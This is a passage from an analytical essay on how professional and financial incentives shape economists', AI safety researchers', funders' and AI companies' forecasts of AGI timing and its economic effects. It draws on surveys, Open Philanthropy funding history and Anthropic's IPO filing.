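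The economists were not typical of their profession either. Those who responded were younger, more often European and less cited than the full group invited. Weighting the answers to correct for years of experience and region made little difference. But only two of the 69 economists came from the pool of famous economists, which included Nobel laureates, so the survey can't show what the profession's leaders think.

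### Do they disagree about AI or about the economy?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists and AI researchers would make similar growth forecasts if they expected equally capable AI.

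Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting the variance of their respondents' forecasts. The LEAP researchers had split theirs into disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty. Adding the scenarios gives four parts instead of two. These are the results for the economists' growth forecasts:

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth, given the scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
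| Disagreement between people about growth, given the scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

To get these figures, the researchers asked each person for a low, middle and high growth forecast (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles), once overall and once assuming rapid progress. They fitted a curve to each set of answers and worked out what the person must expect if progress is not rapid. For example, someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall, gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 4% growth in that case must expect about 2.3% otherwise, because 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2.3 is roughly 2.5. They then pooled everyone's curves and measured how much of the spread came from each source.

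Most of the variance is uncertainty within each person's own forecast. Almost all the rest is disagreement about the effects of AI, which is about 50 times as large as disagreement about its pace. Differences between the professions are small by comparison. Among both the economists and the AI experts, the middle half of each group put the chance of slow progress between 17% and 60%.

The method can detect when disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. The first gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. The second gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2.4% if it doesn't. In this example, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within each scenario accounts for 3%.

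Unlike the real economists, the invented forecasters think rapid progress would add roughly four to six points to growth. The median economist expected 2.0% growth by 2030 in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Two economists who expect rapid progress to add so little can disagree a great deal about how likely it is and still make nearly the same growth forecast. So the 0.3% figure is small partly because most of the economists agree that very capable AI would not change growth much by 2030.

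The calculation also misses some disagreement about pace because it merges the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, they will seem to disagree about economics. But the two scenarios' growth forecasts are so close that, on a rough estimate, separating them would add only one or two percent to the share of variance due to pace.

The result for 2050 is weaker because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two people who agree about 2030 could expect very different things of AI in 2045, and the method would count this as disagreement about the economy. For example, the superforecaster behind Bayesian Investor expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s in both the moderate and the rapid scenario, so the choice between them hardly affected his forecast for 2050.

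Cunningham may still be right about the published models. He describes a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who ran one economic model with different assumptions about AI. When they assumed AI could do every task within 20 years, growth rose to about 18% a year. When they assumed some tasks would always stay beyond AI's reach, the result was business as usual. The economics was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the assumption about AI. But people who build a model may not believe its output. Ege Erdil's team at Epoch AI built a model that predicts growth of 30% a year by 2035, and Erdil has said that he doesn't expect this in the United States over the next ten years.

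### The arithmetic of small effects

The lowest estimate in Cunningham's list comes from the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024. He forecast how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and equipment. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole:

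gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

An earlier study had estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy. Another suggested that automating 23% of those would be profitable within ten years, or 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with AI tools suggested a saving of 27% in labour costs. Since labour is somewhat more than half of what a task costs, the total saving per task is about 15.4%. The gain over ten years is therefore 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.71%, or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowered his estimate to less than 0.55% for the decade.

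Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on a blog by two economists, points out that the 0.71% covers a whole decade, which is easy to miss. Its writer would have found 0.71 percentage points every year plausible, which is ten times the other economist's estimate.

Economists who use the same formula also get very different results. They may have learned the formula in their training, but they have to choose the inputs themselves. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) assumes that AI affects more jobs and saves more over time, and gets about 0.15% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel read the evidence on each input differently and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's figure.

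Acemoglu's estimate is also not a forecast about AGI, because his inputs describe tools like those of 2023, used for a small share of tasks. If AI did 60% of all tasks at half the cost, his formula would give a gain of 30%, or about 2.7% a year for ten years. Even that figure would be doubtful, because the formula relies on Hulten's theorem, which is meant for small changes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, another LessWrong post, makes the more serious objection that the calculation leaves out AI's effect on research, which might be its most important effect on growth. The post criticises the paper for dismissing this effect in a single sentence, and argues that even a mild change, such as more scientists using deep learning, could double the rate of productivity growth.

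### Delay, bottlenecks and two centuries of steady growth

Of three other arguments that economists often give for their forecasts, the most common is that businesses take a long time to adopt a technology and learn to use it well. Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab gives examples in *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (Oman Observer, 2026, first published in The New York Times). Many hospitals kept paper records for decades after they could have replaced them, and videoconferencing existed for years before a pandemic made people use it.

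The economists in the survey expected a similar delay with AI. They forecast that generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024. Even if progress was so rapid that AI was better than any freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent by then, they expected only 24%.

Past technologies did take a long time to affect the economy, but AI may be faster. According to official data cited by the Oman Observer, nearly one in five American companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, doubts that its effects will take decades to appear. Past delays arose partly because existing companies had to retrain workers and develop new processes. Bayesian Investor expects AI to speed up adoption by making it quick to create new companies, staffed mostly by AI, that make the older ones obsolete. If so, the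 speed of adoption depends partly on what AI will be able to do, and a forecast of slow adoption has to make assumptions about that.

The second argument is that the work AI can't do will be a bottleneck that limits growth. Suppose that making a product takes one hour of work that AI can do and one hour that only people can do. If AI does its half instantly and for free, workers can spend all their time on the other half, and output doubles. Spread over 20 years, that adds only 3.5% a year. If AI could do 90% of the work, output would rise tenfold, or about 12% a year. If it could do all the work, human labour would no longer limit output, though energy, chips and land still might. The strength of the argument depends on what AI can't do, and under a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work, a large bottleneck would remain.

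Bottlenecks also change what people spend money on. When software becomes cheap and nursing doesn't, a growing share of spending and employment goes to nursing, and slow progress there holds back the whole economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it seems to influence their forecasts. Care and service workers are now about 46% of the American labour force. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists expected that share to reach 57% by 2050, AI experts expected 50%, and the public expected a fall to 42%. This is some of the clearest evidence in the survey that training affects forecasts, because economists differ from the other groups in the direction suggested by the cost disease, which they learn about from textbooks.

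The third argument is that growth has been steady. Electricity, cars and computers all transformed daily life, but American growth stayed within a fairly narrow range. It averaged about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973, and the computer boom of the late 1990s added only around 0.65 percentage points to annual productivity growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter summary of the survey, reports that several economists doubted a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has.

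That is a good reason to give such growth a low probability, but its strength depends on the period one looks at. Before the Industrial Revolution, a forecaster could have used centuries of very slow growth to rule out the rates that economists now call normal. Earlier inventions also left people with work that machines could not do, and the disagreement about AGI is largely about whether it will too.

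### Explosive growth is economics too

Some economic models predict that growth will become far faster if AI can replace human workers. In a simple textbook economy, doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 23%, because there are fewer people to run each machine. If AI can do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines doubles the workforce too, and output doubles. If technology also improves, output more than doubles, so the economy can invest more and grow faster still.

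The effect is stronger when AI also does research. The number of human researchers depends on the population and grows slowly, but AI researchers could multiply as fast as the economy can build computers for them. More research makes the economy larger, and a larger economy pays for more AI researchers. If growth starts at 3% a year and the rate doubles each time the economy doubles, the first doubling takes about 23 years, the second 12 and the third 6, and all later doublings happen within the first 50 years. This is called hyperbolic growth. No economy could grow this way forever, but one could do so for long enough to become unrecognisable.

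Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models of this kind in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), which Karger and colleagues place at the optimistic end of the economic literature. Trammell, who has worked on the most dramatic models, also co-wrote the survey with its sober forecasts. Karger and his co-authors think Acemoglu agrees with Trammell and Korinek on much of the theory but applies it to a different kind of AI.

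Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, considered nine objections to the idea, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They concluded that none rules out growth ten times as fast as today's, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will happen. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. The survey's respondents were far more cautious, and no group's median forecast came close to a tenfold acceleration, even with rapid AI progress.

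Training in economics can't be the whole reason for doubt about explosive growth, since economists with the same training built the models that predict such growth. Economists learn both a formula for small savings and a theory of self-reinforcing growth, so something else must explain why so many of them start with the formula.

### Is doubt part of being an economist?

Professional identity is one possible explanation. In *The Superiority of Economists*, Fourcade, Ollion and Algan (2015) used citation data to show that economics is unusually insular among the social sciences, and described a steep hierarchy managed tightly from the top. If a few leading departments and journals decide what counts as serious work, young economists have good reason to avoid a subject that the people running them consider science fiction. Insularity could also keep economists from learning what AI researchers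 know, though economists' answers about AI's abilities show little sign of this. The paper is not about AI, so it can show that the profession is able to enforce a view, but not that it has enforced one about AI.

Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who calls himself a "doomer", has written that "publishing academic papers on transformative AI is a nightmare". In his experience, colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be an ordinary tool in people's hands. He wants a new journal on the subject and insists that it be mainstream and listed in the official indexes that universities use to judge research. An unspoken assumption fits the identity explanation better than an argument would, because nobody has to defend it. But reviewers could also reject such papers in good faith, because economists usually test theories against data and nobody has data on an economy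 in which machines do all the work.

Similarly, Korinek said in a New York Times article reprinted by the Oman Observer that many economists shy away from discussing extreme possibilities, such as AI becoming better than humans at everything. He called this "emotionally understandable but practically a really bad idea". In 2026 he was about to take leave from the University of Virginia to join Anthropic. He had been an outlier among economists for years, and if others like him also leave for AI companies, their departures could explain some of the profession's caution.

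A commenter on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* argued that economics isn't special, because doubt about superintelligence in the next decade is normal almost everywhere in academia, and that a growing group of economists takes transformative AI seriously. The second point is easy to confirm. As early as 2021, the economist Benjamin Jones reviewed a long report on whether AI could cause explosive growth and called it thought-provoking and balanced. Another economist, Matt Clancy, debated the same possibility at length with Besiroglu in *The Great Inflection*. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal published a research agenda for the economics of transformative AI. More than a third of the economists in the 2026 survey came from the pool of those who work on AI.

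Some economists have also changed their minds as AI improved. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago was sceptical when ChatGPT came out in 2022. In late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason step by step, he began to think that AI might be as important as the Industrial Revolution, or more so. Others changed their minds in early 2026 after using AI agents that write code. People who mainly wanted to protect their profession's view would have had little reason to respond so quickly to new products, although it became easier for others to change their minds once a few respected economists had done so.

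Economists' forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive are close to those of AI experts, so identity explains little about them. It may explain more about what economists are willing to say would happen next. The models allow growth of 20% or 30% a year, and the evidence doesn't exclude it, but few economists in the survey gave it much weight even after assuming an AI better than humans at most tasks. One who did, quoted by Bayesian Investor, entered 20% for a best case of "material utopia for all" and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless. An economist who forecasts 3% risks little if growth turns out to be far higher, because almost every colleague will have made the same mistake, but one who forecasts 30% will look foolish alone if growth stays near its usual rate.

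## What do AI safety workers and funders stand to gain or lose from a date?

An AI safety researcher's salary, unlike an economist's, might depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI were 60 years away, donors would have less reason to pay for work on its dangers now. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in her essay *The AI Timelines Scam* that such incentives had led people to predict dates for AGI that were too early.

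### Taylor's argument and the replies

According to Taylor, people who say that AGI is near find it easier to raise money, because their projects look more valuable if AGI could come soon. Some of them also keep their reasons secret, saying that publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner, so outsiders can't check whether the reasons are any good. People who publicly criticise the excitement face hostility from their colleagues. If all this is true, the dates that reach the public will probably be too early.

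Taylor's example of a mistreated critic was Gary Marcus, whom several AI researchers had attacked on Twitter. She noticed that their complaints did not imply that AGI was near, and sometimes implied the opposite. One of the researchers she had quoted replied that they were more sceptical than Marcus about AGI arriving soon. That weakens the example, since someone who doubts early dates has no need to defend them by attacking Marcus.

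The blogger Scott Alexander agreed that businesses probably give dates that are too early. But most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, and he thought "lie" and "scam" were the wrong words for honest people with unconscious biases. He mainly objected that Taylor had listed the pressures on only one side. Families and campaign adverts bias some Americans towards the Democratic Party, but an essay about those influences would not show that Democrats are more biased than Republicans.

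Alexander added that readers should not change their minds because of evidence that would exist either way. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the overall bias runs towards early dates or late ones. If it runs early, there is a 95% chance that somebody could write a persuasive essay like Taylor's. If it runs late, the chance is still 90%, because some pressures towards early dates would exist anyway. After reading the essay, the reader's confidence that the bias runs early should be:

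0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

Taylor answered that she could not have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards late dates without lying. Her answer implies that the 90% in the example is much too high. If it were 20%, the reader should end up 83% confident. She also argued that courts do not dismiss a case because a lawyer could argue for anything, and that finding a new pressure does not cancel the old ones. But she accepted that a wish to agree with mainstream opinion would push people towards later dates.

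Other commenters easily found more pressures of that kind, which counts against Taylor's answer. One wrote that many AI researchers remember the "AI winters", when funders lost interest after earlier hype, and see a late date as more respectable and safer for the field's budget. Another argued that secrecy can hide good arguments for early dates as well as bad ones, because people who fear speeding up AGI will not defend their dates in public. A third suggested that such people could still publish the date and state how much of it rests on reasons they won't share.

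Alexander proposed asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Both sides would have learned more from the answers than from another list of motives. Six years later, one commenter admitted to having badly underestimated AI, and wrote that the people promoting it in 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that most others underrated it. Taylor could have been right about the financial incentives and still wrong that the predicted dates were too early.

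### Did a funder favour late dates?

Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complained of almost the opposite bias. He believed that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) expected AGI too late and let that belief control its grants. His main evidence for its timelines was Cotra's 2020 report, which gave a median of about 2050. He recalled staff telling him that her views were representative and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to be based on views like hers. He thought the staff were earnest but did not realise how hard it is to keep "what plays well with our funders and friends" from influencing beliefs about timelines.

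Taylor and Yudkowsky could both be right about how money affects AGI timelines. An applicant gains by agreeing with the funder, whatever date the funder believes. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 might impress a donor who expects it in 2032 and alarm one who expects it in 2050. Funding would then shift the field's dates towards those of its largest funders, and nobody could tell from the existence of grants alone whether the shift was towards early or late dates.

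Yudkowsky had asked for contrary evidence. His complaint also covered effective altruists in Oxford, so Toby Ord replied with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017. Eight staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, including Ord, drew their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, was 27 years earlier than the date AI researchers had given the year before, and almost the same as the Summit attendees' median in 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, also recalled that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra forecast in her report.

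The definition matters here too. Yudkowsky treated Cotra's 2050 as a date for AGI and called the method behind it absurd. Matthew Barnett pointed out that the date was for AI that could make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. He still considers a median of about 2050 reasonable for that, and his own median is around 2045.

Commenting on the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a former grantee accepted that a median of about 30 years was a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's position around 2020, but doubted that it had made much difference to grants for technical research. Another commenter, Buck, shared that doubt and believed that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at AGI arriving in less than 30 years. Many staff thought they could do more good if AGI arrived that soon. Buck cited a 2016 post in which Holden Karnofsky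 said that he gave AGI a better than 10% chance of arriving before 2036, and that he would not otherwise have given AI such a high priority.

A funder whose median forecast for AGI is late can reasonably choose its grants mainly with early AGI in mind. Suppose it gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 90% chance of arriving later or never, and a grant made today does ten times as much good if AGI comes early. The early case contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the grant's expected value, and the late case contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

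Grantees might still have adjusted their opinions to please the funder. The former grantee, who had worked at CHAI, an AI safety research centre, recalled asking someone from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question. The person declined to answer, to avoid influencing people who depended on the funder's money. The grantee accepted that some communities deferred a lot to Open Philanthropy, but thought this was because its staff had a reputation for thinking well. Yudkowsky suspects that researchers knew what the funder wanted without being told. Staff can make this harder to guess by keeping their views private, but researchers can still guess when the funder also publishes long reports on timelines.

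One reader recalled a confidential talk in 2018, hosted by about two people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts took early dates seriously but did not want anyone to repeat this, because they feared others would rush into AI without noticing the danger. Taylor described this kind of secrecy, but here it would have led the public to hear later dates, and the hosts gave up whatever money or attention an early date might have brought them.

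MIRI's experience suggests that reputation can matter more than dates. According to another commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote in its report on one grant to MIRI that the amount could have been anywhere from $0.5 million to $1.5 million, and that staff chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that the funder worried about its own credibility. If so, MIRI's reputation may have cost it up to $1 million, whatever date it gave for AGI.

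Most of this is testimony given many years after the events by people with a side in the argument. Grant totals are more objective, and they don't fit the simple idea that early dates bring in money. 22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, counted $28 million in technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database for 2024, down from a peak in 2022. Excluding grants for testing what AI models can do, the total had fallen by about 80%. Over roughly the same period, AI researchers' date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and Cotra moved hers earlier too.

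The analysis took only a few hours, covers one funder and ends in October 2024. A funder can also cut its grants for many reasons. The analysis can't show whether an individual applicant benefits from giving an early date. To find that out, researchers would need to compare the dates given by successful and unsuccessful applicants, or ask grant reviewers to judge copies of one proposal that differ only in the date.

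### Prizes and paid forecasts

Open Philanthropy has also paid people to disagree with it. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the contest received 135 essays intended to change the funder's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Six won prizes totaling $225,000. One argued that investors in financial markets did not expect such AI within 30 years. Others argued that AI would probably not deceive its makers or that common arguments for catastrophe were weak. Yudkowsky complained that all the money had predictably gone to people arguing for later dates and lower risk.

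Schukraft, who worked at Open Philanthropy, had answered a similar worry when the results came out. He said the judges wanted the best challenges to their own views, and since they were more worried about AI than most people, these would naturally come from sceptics. He did not think the winning essays had changed the judges' views much. This explains the choice of essays on risk well but the choice of essays on dates less well, because an argument for AGI well before 2050 would also have challenged Cotra's report. Marius Hobbhahn argued for this in his essay and won nothing. But five of the six winners were about risk, so the contest provides little evidence about which dates the judges preferred.

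The prizes could also have influenced people outside Open Philanthropy. One commenter thought some of the winning essays were poor and worried that readers would defer to the judges because of the funder's high status, even though Schukraft had warned that the judges did not endorse every conclusion.

The same funder has paid for many of the leading studies of timelines. Cotra wrote her report while working there. It also funded the LEAP panel, the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues, and the eight-week collaboration between skeptics and concerned participants. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute. A researcher who hopes for another grant might avoid a result that makes the funder's work look unnecessary.

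However, the results have often been awkward for a funder that worries about AI. In the other copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter compared Cotra's report with what superforecasters predicted in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. Cotra had predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, while the superforecasters expected the largest run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. If they had been trying to please Open Philanthropy, they should have given much higher figures. Schukraft also notes that Open Philanthropy did not specifically fund the tournament, which ended two months before the $6.3 million in grants.

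Yudkowsky replied that an institution may want to look open to criticism while welcoming it from only one direction, and that forecasters might have sensed this. On that account, the funder would have influenced both the forecasters who agreed with it and those who thought it too worried. Alexander's objection to Taylor applies again, because the forecasts aren't evidence for a theory that would have explained the opposite forecasts equally well.

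### What a date does to a career

Some people in the field stand to lose from early dates, even if those dates attract money to the field as a whole. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor (not the Taylor who wrote about the "scam"), compares scenarios in which AI might fully take over AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Teaching high school and college students about AI safety is worth much less if the year is 2027, because few of them would be ready to help in time. Supporting junior politicians and building a safety community in China are also worth less, while detailed plans that rely on today's techniques are worth more.

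Someone who runs a summer school or a new research institute that needs ten years to train its staff has a professional reason to hope for a later AGI date, while someone who writes emergency plans has a reason to prefer an early one.

Doctoral students face a sharper version of this choice. Suppose a student begins a five-year doctorate in January 2026 and gives AGI a 53% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. By that forecast, the degree will more likely than not come too late to help with the work before AGI. If the student leaves for a safety job, they will have a motive to keep believing in an early date, because it justifies giving up the degree. If they are still enrolled in 2029, they will have a motive to believe in a late one. The money and time already spent should not affect the forecast, but people find it hard to ignore sunk costs.

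Savings can also create a stake in either direction. Someone who stops paying into a pension because they expect AGI by 2030 would be poorer if it came in 2060, which gives them a motive to doubt evidence of delay. Others invest based on their forecasts. The commenter who compared the cost predictions wrote that Open Philanthropy's advisers had earned unusually large returns by betting on faster AI progress than the markets expected. Those returns gave the advisers good reason to trust their judgement, but they may also have stood to lose money if they were wrong.

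Family plans probably give people who think AGI would be deadly the opposite incentive. In December 2022, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". He meant it as a caution against hype about ChatGPT, though one reader took it to imply even odds of human extinction by late 2028. A parent who believed that forecast would have a strong reason to look for mistakes in the argument for it. Wishful thinking and career incentives can therefore bias the same person in the safety field in opposite directions.

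### An organisation that changed course

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, recently gave itself a larger stake in an early date. In March, Bowerman (2025) announced in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that the organization would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, while keeping its existing advice on other subjects online. Its reason was that companies might plausibly develop AGI by 2030. The April version on its own website, 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), gives the timeframe as "within the next decade" instead.

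In this case, the organisation held its belief before it had a stake in being right, as people do when they join a field because of what they already think. But it has a stake now, because if AGI began to look 40 years away, the organisation would have to admit that it had steered its readers badly and change direction again.

A reader called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours could limit this problem by committing in advance to return to its broader work if investment in AI fell below a stated sum, or if models failed a stated test by 2030. Staff would then choose the conditions before they had spent years on the new strategy. The organisation has said it is open to changing its mind if it gets important new information about its work, but that leaves much more room for interpretation.

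Its funding might survive such a reversal. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post by a critic of early dates, predicts a financial crash far larger than the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which shook effective altruism. The crash might make people doubt the movement's claim that AGI is near, though the critic thinks it is too early to tell. The critic does not expect the movement's funding to run out. If that is right, people in the safety field have less to lose financially from a late date than Taylor assumes, although they could still lose standing.

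### Does work count for more if AGI is near?

The link between early dates and funding also depends on the assumption, which MacAskill and Mia Taylor dispute, that effort does the most good if AGI arrives soon. Many people believe this because few others are working on that case and the danger of AI taking control from humans is greater. MacAskill and Taylor use "leverage" to mean the good that an effort would do in a given scenario. A funder should multiply each scenario's leverage by its probability, so even someone who thinks AGI is likely to arrive in 2027 may have reason to plan for 2035.

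If AGI arrives later, resources will have more time to grow. Effective altruism has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2 to 6 times as large after eight years and 6 to 55 times as large after 18. But governments and other donors would also have more time to act, so the movement's contribution might matter less.

MacAskill and Taylor also ask how good the future would be if people did prevent an AI takeover. They each estimated four probabilities, every one of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone well. These are Taylor's:

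| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% |
| The world avoids other catastrophes, such as major wars | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% |
| They avoid serious mistakes in working out and agreeing on what to do | 50% | 55% | 40% |
| All four (the product) | 21% | 27% | 16% |

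Forethought prints 14% for the last figure, but the four estimates multiply to 16%. With either figure, 2035 is the best date. Coups and hasty decisions are more likely if AI research is automated by 2027. By 2045 China is more likely to lead, which Taylor and MacAskill both expect to increase the risk that a few people seize power. Preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if people could reduce the risk of takeover by that much more in the 2027 scenario.

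They think experienced researchers who can start now may well pass this test. Funders probably don't pass it, because nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, so funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should tentatively plan for dates around 2045. A donor who accepts this advice gains little by believing AGI will arrive in 2027 rather than 2035, and someone applying to that donor for money has less reason to name the earlier year.

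MacAskill and Taylor say their estimates could easily have favoured the earliest scenario if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. The argument also covers a narrow range of dates. Safety leaders' median of 2033 is close to the middle scenario, and the LEAP experts' 2050 is only five years after the last one. People in the safety field could therefore move their forecasts a long way towards the experts' without losing the case for their work. A donor who came to expect AGI in 2100 would have much stronger reasons to spend the money on something else.

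## What do AI companies and their academic critics stand to gain or lose from a date?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic began marketing its shares to the public with a video for investors. In the video, chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the former German health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible. Amodei did not give a date for AGI, but his prediction makes little sense unless very capable AI arrives soon. He may well believe it, but he was also trying to raise money from his audience, which is a more direct stake than a safety researcher has in a grant.

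### How an early date pays

Investors pay more for profits that come sooner. Suppose they believe that a company will be worth $1 trillion when it builds AGI, ignore the rest of its business, and want a return of 15% a year. They should then value it at:

value today = $1 trillion / 1.15^(years until AGI)

The company is worth about $658 billion if investors expect AGI in three years, $247 billion if they expect it in ten, and $61 billion if they expect it in 20. An executive who persuades them of the earliest date can raise far more money by selling the same number of shares.

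The effect on ordinary staff is less obvious. An engineer who owns 0.001% of this company has shares worth $6.6 million if investors expect AGI in three years and $2.5 million if they expect it in ten. That gives her a reason to hope for an early date. But her private forecast doesn't move the share price, and if her forecast is too early, she may keep shares she should have sold. Share ownership therefore explains executives' public statements better than it explains the high expectations of Anthropic's staff.

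A start-up founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that the leading AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that this depends on managing investors' expectations and showing revenue growth. The study consists of interviews with 25 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits in August and September 2025. Some of the more sceptical researchers thought that frontier companies exaggerate because they answer to investors rather than to peer reviewers. It is harder, however, for a company to exaggerate its revenue growth than its forecasts.

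An early date also helps the companies hire. Interviewees at the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, and someone who expects AGI in three years has a reason to want to work where it will be built. Because of this selection effect, company staff would give early dates even if their shares didn't influence them.

Politicians also pay more attention to a near date. In September 2026 Amodei warned that in six months to a year an AI might be able to use a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Some critics see such warnings as advertising. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial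 Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) describes a related suspicion that companies stress extreme outcomes to make their work seem more significant and to distract people from harms they are already causing. The panel adds that one can reasonably wonder whether a company benefits from telling people that its technology will end humanity.

### What an early date costs

Anthropic listed many of the risks in the prospectus it had to file before selling shares. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risks out of 335. One is that the company's models could improve faster than its safety measures, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and a damaged reputation. Another is liability. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Nolan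 also lists nationalisation among the political risks. If a company convinces a government that its product will soon be decisive in war, the government may want to own the company.

The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe, because the law requires companies to disclose risks and a long list helps protect them from later lawsuits. But the drawbacks are real, and a company that described its product as ordinary software would avoid some of them.

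Spending on computing is better evidence of belief. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, although customers can cut their use quickly. An executive who privately expected slow progress would be reckless to sign such contracts. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had underestimated how much computing it would need, so its expectations have not always been too high.

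The contracts don't prove that anyone at Anthropic expects AGI soon, since demand for AI could grow for years without it. But once a company has promised the money, it needs demand to rise quickly, which gives its leaders a new reason to believe in rapid progress. 80,000 Hours took on a similar stake when it reorganised its work around an early date.

Missed promises also do damage, but the damage comes late. Nobody will know until about 2036 whether Amodei was right about cancer, and investors had to decide about the shares long before then. His warning about the internet was riskier for his reputation, because anyone can check it by September 2027.

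### When "AGI" was a term in a contract

For almost seven years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technologies. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute over billions of dollars.

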